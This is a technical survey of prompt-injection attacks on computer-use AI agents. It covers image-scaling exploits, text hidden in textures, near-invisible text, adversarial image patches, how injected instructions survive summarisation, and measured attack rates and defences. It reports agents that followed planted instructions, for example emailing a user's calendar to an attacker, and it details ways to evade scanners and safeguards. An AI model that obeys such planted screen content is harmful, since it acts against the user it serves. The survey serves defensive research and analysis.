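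Consider shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes one new pixel, which is a weighted sum of the old ones:

new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆

The weights add up to 1, but resizing methods distribute them differently. The table shows the smallest change (by sum of squares) that makes the new pixel 100 levels brighter. Its values apply when the method samples at the centre of the block and does no extra smoothing.

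| Method | Where the weight is | What the attacker has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 pixel of 16 | one pixel, by 100 |
| Bilinear | 4 pixels of 16 | four pixels, by 100 |
| Bicubic (a common version) | mostly 4 pixels of 16 | four pixels, by about 77, and the rest by less than 9 |
| Averaging | all 16 equally | all 16 pixels, by 100 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker can control the whole shrunken picture by changing one pixel in sixteen. A person looking at the original sees mostly the other fifteen, with perhaps some faint speckle. With averaging, each block of sixteen pixels must be as bright on average as the single pixel that replaces it, so the attacker can't hide the change.

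The amount of shrinking matters as much as the method. Nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing each use a fixed number of pixels for each output pixel, however large the block is. At a factor of eight, nearest neighbour uses only 1 pixel in 64. For current Claude models, a 4K screenshot shrinks by a factor of 1.5, so a block holds about two pixels and leaves the attacker little room. Some software also uses anti-aliasing, which makes the attack harder by spreading the weights over more of the block.

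### Tests on production systems

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on commercial AI products. Its main demonstration, described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), targeted Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. A user uploaded an innocent-looking picture. When the software shrank the picture, instructions appeared in it, and the agent followed them by emailing the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

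The theft also depended on a permissive setting. The agent reached the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and by default that connection approved every action without asking the user. With a confirmation step, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have stopped the email.

Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original picture, not the shrunken one that the model received. The researchers first had to work out how each product resized images, because software libraries implement the same method differently. They uploaded test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles and examined the distortions. For bicubic resizing, they used a picture with large dark areas and brightened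 the pixels there that the algorithm weights heavily. When the picture was shrunk, the background turned red and the lettering stayed black.

These are demonstrations with no success rates, and in the main one the user gave the agent the attacker's image as a file. Attacking a screenshot is harder. The attacker's picture is only part of the screen, so the attacker doesn't know exactly which of its pixels will most affect the resized image. Scrolling the page by one pixel could change which ones do. The browser may also have resized the picture to fit the page before the harness captures the screen. A wallpaper would work better for the attacker because it stays in one place.

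*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, extends the idea to other automatic conversions. These include dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

Zeeshan and Satti automated the search for such pictures. Their program makes small changes to an image, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reply and adjusts the changes. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, though their abstract gives 84.5%. This is weak evidence about scaling because they report no comparison with the same pictures unshrunk, so ordinary adversarial noise might explain the result. They also used 20 images and one model, and counted changed decisions as successes. They call the changes imperceptible, but the largest averaged about 56 levels out of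 255.

### Text that appears at small sizes

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues used a different method and measured it more carefully. They had an image generator draw busy scenes, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, with the letters of an instruction built into the pattern of light and dark. At full size, the texture hides the letters. Shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the broad shapes, much as squinting does. The attacker doesn't need to know how the image will be resized.

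Zhao and colleagues made 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and showed them to four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reported the hidden text in the shrunken copy but not in the full-size picture. This tests what models can read, and the researchers don't claim that a person would miss the text.

| Shrunken size | Shrinking factor | Average attack success rate |
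|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 64×64, rates for individual models ranged from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. But computer-use agents rarely shrink screenshots that much. A 4K screenshot shrinks by a factor of 2.7 for the Claude 4.6 family and 1.5 for later Claude models, which accept a 1920×1080 screenshot at full size. If the shrinking factor matters most, these agents are near the bottom of the table. The main exception is OpenAI's "low" setting, which shrinks a 4K screenshot by a factor of 7.5.

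An agent that read the hidden text also didn't necessarily obey it. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and had two agents use those pages. The Gemini 3 Flash agent noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline condition, but took a relevant malicious action in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. For GPT-4o, malicious actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. With 300 cases per agent, those increases amount to five extra incidents for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o.

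### Does shrinking destroy adversarial perturbations?

Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it could protect agents from the small computed pixel changes described earlier. It would do so only if the agent shrinks its screenshots, the shrinking wipes out the changes, and the attacker cannot plan for it.

Many agents don't shrink their screenshots. OpenAI recommends sending them at full size, current Claude models accept a 1920×1080 screenshot without resizing, and a developer who follows Anthropic's advice may set the virtual display to 1280×720 from the start.

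Shrinking a screenshot weakens a perturbation that the attacker computed without accounting for it. If the changes were random and independent from pixel to pixel, averaging seven of them, roughly what the older Claude limit does to a 4K screen, would leave a little over a third of their strength. But adversarial changes aren't random, and an attacker can give neighbouring pixels the same change so that averaging preserves it. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which doesn't average pixels, discards most of the changes and keeps the rest at full strength.

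Resizing fails as a defense mainly because attackers can plan for it. Each pixel in the resized image is a weighted sum of original pixels, so attackers can easily calculate how a change to the original will affect the result. Aichberger and colleagues included a differentiable approximation of resizing when they computed their patches. Anthropic publishes code that gives the exact size to which its servers will shrink an image.

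The attacker usually doesn't know the size of the user's screen. The same patch might shrink by a factor of 2.7 on one computer and not at all on another, and a zoom command would change its scale again. The attacker can compute a patch that works at several scales, but that is harder. Shrinking is therefore a moderate obstacle to an attacker who takes this step and a larger one to an attacker who doesn't. This is a rough estimate, because none of the scaling studies above measured how many perturbations survive shrinking on an agent's screenshots.

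### Defences

The simplest defence against image-scaling attacks is to avoid shrinking images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead. A computer-use agent can do the equivalent by using a virtual display at a size the model accepts, which also removes the need to convert coordinates. The browser will still shrink large pictures to fit a page, but any text this reveals appears on the screen, where a user who is watching can read it too. This defence isn't always available to an agent that works on someone's own 4K monitor, unless the provider accepts full-size screenshots.

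If the harness must shrink the screenshot, averaging every pixel in each block prevents the attack that depends on a few heavily weighted pixels. It doesn't stop Zhao and colleagues' method, because averaging reveals their hidden letters. They tried averaging, a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking as defences on 100 pictures, in a separate test where 68% of attacks succeeded without any defence. With these defences, 67% to 69% succeeded.

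Comparing the picture at several sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called ScaleGuard, in which a model reads the full-size picture and nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the original. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack pictures and rejected none of 70 clean ones. After one round in which the attacker could train against the detector, the attack success rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new pictures.

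ScaleGuard reads every picture ten times, though, which would add a lot of computation for an agent that takes hundreds of screenshots. The clean pictures in its test were matched to the attack images, not taken from ordinary desktops, so the test doesn't show how often it would reject a normal screen.

Trail of Bits also recommends always showing users the picture that the model receives, even in command-line tools. That makes sense for someone uploading a single image, but it is less useful for an agent working through 250 steps in a background window, because hardly anyone will inspect each screenshot. Automatic scanners can inspect every screenshot, but they have to scan the shrunken picture, not the original. Anthropic's current tool meets this condition because the harness shrinks each screenshot before returning it, and Anthropic's classifiers scan what the harness returns.

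## The model's input: user instructions and screen content together

After resizing the screenshot, the harness sends it to the model with several pieces of text. The user and the developer wrote some of this material, while strangers wrote the web pages, messages and advertisements shown in the screenshot. The model receives everything at once and has to determine which words to treat as instructions.

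### What one request contains

| Part of the input | Who wrote the words in it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and list of commands | the developer and the model's provider | text |
| User's request | the user | text |
| Record of earlier steps | the model, plus short reports from the harness | text and older screenshots |
| Parser's list, if there is a parser | the parser, partly copying words from the screen | text |
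| Current screenshot | anyone whose content is on the screen | image |

In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments with malicious image patches, the text was 4,000 to 5,200 tokens long. Anthropic's May 2026 guidance puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, depending on resolution. By the company's formula, a 1280×720 screenshot takes up 1,196 tokens, and a 1920×1080 screenshot, which only the newer Claude models accept at full size, takes up 2,691. By comparison, a user's request to open a sign-up page and press Submit is about ten tokens long, roughly a hundredth of a small screenshot.

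A vision-language model typically turns each text token and each image patch into a list of numbers, then processes all the lists as one sequence. Words in a screenshot enter the model as image patches instead of text tokens, but a model that can read button labels can also read full sentences on the screen.

The input carries some labels. Each message in a conversation with Claude has one of two roles, "user" or "assistant". According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness returns each screenshot as a "tool result", a labelled block inside a user message. The person's request and a stranger's advertisement in a screenshot therefore both arrive in user messages, and the block's label distinguishes them. A parser's list of screen elements may not have even that label if the harness pastes it into the prompt beside the request.

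### What happens to old screenshots

Every step can add another screenshot to the model's context window, which is the total input it can take at once. Anthropic estimates that well under 100 screenshots can fill a 200,000-token window. Even at 1280×720, a 250-step task with one screenshot per step would need about 300,000 tokens for the screenshots alone.

The simplest remedy is to drop old screenshots. Anthropic suggests keeping the three newest and replacing older ones with a short placeholder, in batches of 25. Batching saves money because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for the opening part of a request if it matches that of the previous request, and replacing a screenshot at every step would keep changing that part.

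Batching also affects security, because a screenshot with planted instructions can stay in the model's input for more than 20 steps after the agent has left the page. Anthropic's sample code never replaces the first screenshot, so whatever was on the screen at the start stays even longer.

Removing a screenshot doesn't remove what the model wrote about it. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the page requires a software update first, that remark stays in the record, in the model's own words, after the screenshot is gone.

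Anthropic recommends compaction for tasks longer than about 50 actions. When the input reaches around 150,000 tokens, a model summarises the whole conversation, and the summary replaces all of it except a few recent screenshots. Anthropic's example prompt for this step includes an instruction to preserve all user instructions verbatim, including every "must" and "do not" and any correction that changed the approach. It also has sections for rules and exceptions discovered along the way, actions taken, errors, progress and the next step.

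An injected instruction could survive summarisation. If the model has recognised that a sentence on a web page came from a stranger, it should leave the sentence out of the user's instructions or describe it as an attempted trick. But if it has already accepted the sentence as part of the task, the summary will probably preserve it, perhaps in a more dangerous form. The example prompt has no field for where an instruction came from, so the attacker's sentence could end up as plain text under the heading "User instructions", with the screenshot that showed its origin deleted. It could also appear as a rule discovered during the task, or as the next step. This is an inference from the prompt's wording, not an experimental result. Asking for the source of each instruction in the summary would be a simple precaution.

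### Is the weakness structural?

There is a simple argument that agents will always be open to prompt injection. An agent must read the screen to do its work, nothing in its input reliably marks who wrote which words, and its training has taught it to follow instructions, so anyone who can put words on the screen can give it orders. OpenAI came close to accepting this conclusion in December 2025, when it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

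An agent must read the screen, and often it must also follow instructions that appear there. It may need to follow an error message's instruction to save the file first, enter a date in the format a form requires, or work through a to-do list in a document at the user's request. An agent that ignored every instruction on the screen would be immune to injection, but it would fail at many ordinary tasks.

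The claim about missing labels is only partly true, because the tool-result label does show the model that a picture came from the computer and not from the user. But that one label covers the whole screenshot, which may contain the user's to-do list, a warning from the operating system and a stranger's advertisement. The model has to tell these apart by appearance, which an attacker can imitate. For example, a web page can draw a box that looks just like a system dialog.

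Another limitation of the label is that its effect depends on the model's training. A language model receives commands and data through one channel, so it lacks a protection available in database software, which can receive the two separately to prevent anything in the data from becoming a command.

The claim that models follow instructions because developers trained them to was closer to the truth in 2024 than it is now. Developers also train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Wu and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had done this with GPT-4o. Anthropic says it does this with Claude through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good behaviour. Claude encounters planted instructions in simulated web pages and applications, and is rewarded for correctly identifying them and refusing to follow them.

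A model can therefore read an instruction without obeying it. In Zhao and colleagues' test with letters hidden in textures, the Gemini 3 Flash agent noticed the instruction in most cases but rarely acted on it. So the structural argument is a good reason to doubt that any model can guarantee that no attack will succeed, but it gives little indication of how often attacks will succeed, which has to be measured in experiments.

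### Attacks in readable words

Rehberger's one-sentence attack and Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups both date from 2024, and developers have several times since replaced the models they fooled. But the weakest phone agent in Deivasigamani and colleagues' 2026 tests still followed planted instructions most of the time.

The words can be almost invisible to a person. On a white background, every pixel has the value 255 for red, green and blue. Letters with the value 250 are very hard for a person to see, but the screenshot records the difference exactly. Models vary in whether they can read such faint text, and an attacker can test this by showing the same picture to the public product. Unlike computed pixel changes, faint text requires no knowledge of the model's weights. Heavy shrinking or compression may blur the letters away. If the letters survive, software that scans the screenshot is better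 placed to detect them than a person supervising the agent, because the software gets the same pixel values as the model.

The broadest recent comparison between companies' models comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt injection competitions. It developed its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Competitors wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across several of them. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical computer use. The attacker aims to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making a payment the user didn't intend.

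These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety and capability report published with the model on 1 September. Each figure is the probability that the attacker finds at least one successful attack within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
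| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. The other companies' public services may have had their own protections.

These figures combine all three settings, but most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical computer use. The success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% there, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is also most vulnerable in graphical computer use. The figures alone don't establish the cause, but they would fit the point about labels, since a coding agent can receive each file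 as a separate item, while a screenshot combines content from many authors in one picture.

A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on an earlier version of this benchmark. The September report, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. That makes the comparison fairer, but every model in the table therefore faced attacks that were not written for it, whereas a determined attacker would write new ones.

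### Classifiers that scan screenshots

Training changes how the model responds to a planted instruction. Anthropic also runs classifiers, which it calls probes, on the model's input to check for text hidden in pages, instructions inside images and deceptive interface elements. The probes run in parallel with the model, so they add almost no delay, and Anthropic doesn't charge for them.

When a classifier flags a screenshot given to the computer-use tool, the system steers the model to check with the user that the instruction is really theirs before acting on it. This is sensible because the input doesn't label who wrote each instruction, and only the user knows whether it was theirs. The check works less well when nobody is there to answer, so Anthropic lets developers opt out in those cases.

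The classifiers don't cover every agent built on Claude, either. In May 2026 they ran automatically only for developers using Anthropic's official computer-use tool. Many developers write their own screenshot and click commands instead, and Anthropic was still working on protection for them.

Anthropic also advises developers to remind the model, in the system prompt, that text on web pages and in emails doesn't come from the user. The reminder is easy to add, but developers have little reason to rely on it, because a similar instruction made no difference to GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

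The quality of the classifiers has made a large difference. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment and adapted to the model's responses. With no safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Three other models showed the same pattern. For example, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 fell from 13.8% to 10.8% with the original safeguards and to 1.9% with the improved set.

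### Injection rates for computer use in 2026

Attacks on agents that click through a graphical interface succeeded much more often at the start of the year. VentureBeat reports that in February, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Those numbers also show why the allowed number of attempts matters so much. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

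1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 17.8% and k at 200, this is practically 100%. The measured figure is lower, at 78.6%, because the attack succeeded quickly in some scenarios but failed in all 200 attempts in others.

For the September system card, Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total, and had trained on those scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that got the model to follow an injected instruction, and the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

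| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% (4 of 14) | 3.29% (5 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% (7 of 14) | 1.04% (4 of 14) |

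Fable 5.1's rate comes from two successful attempts, and Anthropic says its difference from Opus 5 with thinking, which had five, could be noise. The improvement since February is too large to be noise. Opus 4.6's 78.6% matches 11 out of 14 scenarios, so the two tests probably had the same number of scenarios. If so, the number of scenarios the attacker could break within 200 attempts fell from 11 to 2 in seven months, though the scenarios and the attacker may have changed between the tests.

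The attacker succeeded five times here against Opus 5 with thinking, and about 100 times without it. Reasoning first gives the model a chance to detect that an instruction has nothing to do with the user's request. But in one of the coding tests described below, Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking than without.

The probes made surprisingly little difference in most rows of this table. For Opus 5 without thinking, they cut the attack success rate from 3.61% to 0.42% in Gray Swan's coding tests, but only from 3.57% to 3.29% in the graphical tests. Perhaps they are worse at detecting instructions in pictures than in text. With only 14 scenarios, though, a single attack that gets past the probes can dominate the result, and they cut successful attacks on Sonnet 5 without thinking by almost four-fifths.

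Anthropic's separate browser test has more scenarios, with 110 environments in which the agent meets the attack through a screenshot or by reading the page. Each environment gets 10 attempts. The attacks come from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and a script checks whether they worked. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with Anthropic's strongest protection, none did. That protection combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the probes alone.

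The risk was also uneven across environments. All 29 successes behind the 2.64% average came from 10 of the 110 environments, where the attacks worked about three times in ten. An attacker who finds a situation like that can exploit it many times. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, and it can reach every agent that summarises one of them.

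Of the 29 successful browser attempts, 21 were against an older model rather than Fable 5.1. An older model answers when one of Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request, which happened in about 16% of browser attempts. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts and 0.9% of the rest. The requests that trigger the switch may simply be harder cases, and on the Gray Swan benchmark the switch made no difference. But an attacker might be able to trigger it deliberately by putting text about hacking on the page, so that one safeguard weakens another.

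The low attack success rates in graphical tests may be partly due to the attacker's limits. For coding tests, Gray Swan has also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with thinking and no probes, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%. Probes reduced the new version's rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without probes, its rate was 56.87%. Every success came on a request that the older model answered in Fable 5.1's place, and the attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

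Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the exact scenarios it will face. Real attackers usually don't know the setup they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Even so, Opus 5 looked nearly immune in coding until it was tested against a stronger attacker. The system card reports that attacker's results only for coding, so the 0.07% rate in graphical environments is best read as a result against one particular attacker.

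Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic had also introduced a successor to Fable 5.1 by 11 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

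## Image patches computed to produce a chosen output

A malicious image patch has slightly altered pixels that make the model produce a reply the attacker wrote in advance. The patch contains no planted sentences, so training a model to ignore them does not address this attack, and a scanner that looks for suspicious text in the screenshot finds nothing.

These patches also have a more exact target than planted instructions. A planted instruction to download a file leaves the agent to work out which buttons to press, while Aichberger and colleagues fixed the agent's complete reply, including every command needed for the harmful action. In their experience, attacks that only steer an agent towards a goal often fail because the compromised agent can't put the right commands together. An exact target avoids that problem but probably makes a patch harder to transfer to another model.

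### The optimisation problem

Call the screenshot with the parser's boxes s′, the pixel changes δ, and the reply the attacker wants y. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimise L( f( text, q( s′ + δ ) ), y )

where f is the model, q is the resizing step and "text" is everything the model receives in words. L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to write y:

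L = −log P(y₁) − log P(y₂ | y₁) − … − log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply y. Each P is the probability that the model outputs a token of y after receiving the text, the picture and the earlier tokens of y. If the model were certain to output y, L would be zero.

The attacker uses the model's weights to lower L in small steps, often thousands of them. Aichberger and colleagues stopped when the model gave every token of y a probability above 99%.

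That threshold is less strict than it sounds. At temperature 0, the setting with no randomness, the model always writes the most likely token, so 99% per token guarantees the whole reply. At temperature 1, it draws each token according to its probability. The two replies in the study are 33 and 52 tokens long, so at exactly 99% per token the model would produce them in full only 0.99³³ = 72% and 0.99⁵² = 59% of the time. The finished patches did better than this, so most tokens must have been well above the threshold.

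### Meeting the constraints

An attacker who posts an image controls only that image, so Aichberger and colleagues kept the perturbation δ at zero outside a chosen region. On the desktop, this region was a 1000 by 1000 pixel square in the middle of a 3239 by 2159 screenshot, about one-seventh of the screen. On the social media site, it was the picture in a post, which was slightly smaller at 900 by 900 pixels.

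Screenshots store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the calculation produces fractions. After each step, Aichberger and colleagues rounded the changes, limited them to 25 levels, and kept every pixel between 0 and 255. Most studies of this kind allow 8 to 16 levels. On the desktop, they faded the changes out towards the corners of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3. The researchers describe their changes as imperceptible, but 25 levels across a whole photo could well show up as grain.

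The patch must also leave the parser's output unchanged and still work after resizing, so the researchers held the parser's boxes and list fixed and used a differentiable approximation of resizing.

The last constraint comes from the action API, which ignores text in the wrong format. Aichberger and colleagues wrote each target output y as a complete program in the format that Windows Agent Arena executes. That benchmark's agent can run free-form Python, so a single reply can open a program, type into it and press Enter. One of the two target programs fills the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website. A harness with a narrower set of commands would leave the attacker fewer programs to choose from.

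### Results on Windows Agent Arena

The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Most tests used the 11-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. The researchers computed patches using 12 user requests and, for each setting, 12 screenshots. They tested the patches with 12 other requests and, for each setting, 12 other screenshots. The model replied five times to each combination.

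An attack counted as a success only if the model's reply matched y exactly. This test is strict because a slightly different program that still did the damage would count as a failure, but it is also lenient because it checks only what the model wrote, not what happened to the computer.

The ranges below cover four patches, one for each program in each setting.

| Patch computed for | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
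|---|---|---|---|
| one request and one screenshot | the same pair | 100% | 100% |
| one request and one screenshot | new requests, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| one request and one screenshot | same request, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | the same requests and screenshots | 100% | 90–93% |
| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | new requests and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
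| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | new requests, new screenshots and a new parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

The zeros are surprising because the new screenshots were not very different. Only the icons had moved on the desktop, and the social media site showed different posts below the attacker's. The model processes the whole picture together, so a patch tuned to one screen can fail when another part of it changes.

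Computing the patch on many screens at once solved this, but it raised the number of steps from 600 to 20,000 on the desktop and from 3,000 to 28,000 on the social media site. An attacker only has to compute the patch once, though, and can then post the same picture anywhere.

In these tests, the agent encountered the patch on its first step. A real agent would usually come across a post after several other steps, with a record of them in its input. To test the patches under these conditions, Aichberger and colleagues started the agent from an empty desktop and asked it to summarise the latest content on the site. The agent got there in one to ten steps, and they then inserted the patches into the screenshots. At temperature 0, the two patches succeeded 100% and 61% of the time with feeds they had been computed on, and 67% and 42% of the time with new feeds. Both had succeeded 100% of the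 time with new feeds when there were no earlier steps, so the extra text in the input seems to weaken the attack.

At temperature 1, the rates with new feeds were 45% and 38%. The agent reached the site in only one of its five runs at that temperature, so both rates presumably depend on a single history.

### From a pasted patch to a real screen

Aichberger and colleagues inserted their patches digitally into screenshots of the same resolution, always at the same position and with nothing covering them. On a real computer, windows cover the wallpaper, posts move as the user scrolls, and screen sizes differ. The experiments didn't measure how much of this variation a patch can tolerate and still work.

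Later attacks tolerate changes in the image's position better because they no longer aim for one fixed reply. Seip and Hein (2026) attacked online shopping agents in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*. Their attacker is a seller who can change one product photo by at most 8 levels and doesn't know where in the grid it will appear. A click command contains coordinates, so the attacker would need the model to output different text for every position.

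Seip and Hein therefore targeted attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. They maximised the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the seller's photo:

share = attention on the photo ÷ attention on the whole screenshot

They averaged over all five grid positions and varied the competing products. When the agent navigated a mock shopping site by itself, it chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% for an unaltered photo. On the open model Qwen3-VL, the rates were 81% to 94%, while an attack that optimised the model's output directly reached only 33% to 65%. Han and colleagues' images also worked in positions they hadn't used for optimisation. But in both cases the agent only picks the wrong item from a list, which is much less useful to an attacker than running a program.

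Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) point out in *EnvInjection* that a computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor, using a file called a colour profile, and that a screenshot records the adjusted colours. This is an obstacle to attacks that change a web page's pixels. When they computed pixel changes on screenshots, as Aichberger and colleagues and others do, and then put those changes into a web page, the attack success rate was 0% on all five models they tried.

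Training a neural network to imitate the colour adjustment and including it in the optimisation raised the success rate to about 97%. Success meant that the agent produced exactly the click the attacker wanted. The attacker needs to know which monitors to expect, but profiles for common monitors are public. The method also requires control over the page's code, and an attacker with that control has easier ways to attack the agent.

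The 0% result is a serious reason for caution about results from pasted images, but it doesn't directly test Aichberger and colleagues' patches. An agent running on a virtual display may not adjust colours. Seip and Hein's photos also worked in a browser, even though the method they describe includes no correction for colour adjustment.

Websites often also compress uploaded images. Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* reported that the hidden command survived resizing and compression. Aichberger and colleagues' paper accounts for resizing but mentions recompression only as a possible defence.

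*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether attacks survive uploading. The researchers perturbed product photos on 60 shopping pages, optimising the changes to withstand compression and rescaling. They then halved the size of each photo, compressed it and enlarged it again, roughly as a website might. Successful attacks fell from 37 to 31, so an attacker can plan for an upload. However, the changes were as large as 64 levels and easy to see, although people could still recognise the products.

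### Transfer between open models

All of these attacks require the weights of some model, and it matters a great deal whether that model must be the one the victim uses.

Aichberger and colleagues computed one desktop patch against three Llama models together, which took about 74,000 steps. At temperature 1, the patch worked at least 92% of the time on each of them. One of the three was the instruction-trained version of the 90-billion-parameter Llama, on which the patch hardly ever failed. They then tried the patch on the version of that model without instruction training, and it never worked at any temperature. It made the attacker's text slightly more likely, but nowhere near likely enough for the model to produce it.

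In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed images that make a model answer harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the models they were computed for, even when there were eight of them. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with a model the image was computed for.

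Schaeffer and colleagues found exceptions only among near-copies of the attacked model. On three models that had the same starting point and differed only in some extra training data, the score for harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Images computed against eight close relatives of a target together brought the score on most targets near its maximum. But even the same model became much less vulnerable after more training on the same data. The researchers say only that they failed to find transferable images, not that none exist.

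More recent attacks on agents have transferred better within a model family. Han and colleagues' images worked in 81% to 94% of attempts on a close relative of the original target, such as the next version of the same model, but in only 4.5% to 24% of attempts on a different architecture. Seip and Hein also report transfer to fine-tuned versions of the models they attacked. Several capable open models have licences that allow commercial use, and companies fine-tune them to build their own agents. An attacker could download the original model and develop an attack on it without access to the company's version.

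These attacks carried over but the Llama patch failed completely, probably in large part because the patch's target text was longer. If each token of the attacker's text had a 90% chance of coming out right on the new model, an eight-token click command would succeed 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, but a 33-token program only 0.9³³ = 3%. Instruction training may also have changed how the model begins its replies, and a single wrong token at the start is enough to fail an exact match. Nobody has separated these explanations in an experiment.

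### Does scale make up for the failures?

Aichberger and colleagues argue that an attack would be dangerous even if it rarely succeeded. If computer-use agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that works one time in a million would compromise hundreds of computers.

The arithmetic is correct, but the overall rate is a product of several things:

overall rate = share of agents running an attacked model × chance of meeting an uncovered patch × success rate once met

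If 1% of agents run a model the attacker has optimised for, one in ten thousand of those encounters the patch, and the patch then always works, the attack succeeds against one in a million agents. None of these inputs is measured, but they aren't absurd, and an attacker can post a picture many times. The argument seems broadly sound to me for people who run agents on popular open models.

If a patch never works on a model, it will fail against every agent that uses that model, no matter how many users there are. Aichberger told Scientific American that he and his colleagues need access to the model inside an agent to design the attack.

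The study also describes a worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the patch for other agents to find. This would make agents more likely to encounter the patch, but it wouldn't help the patch work on a different model. The study leaves the worm for future work, and Scientific American knew of no real attacks using such patches when it covered the study in 2025.

### Closed models in 2026

An attacker targeting a model with private weights has to compute the changes on public models and hope that they transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) improves on earlier transfer methods, but still finds direct transfer less effective against commercial models than against open ones.

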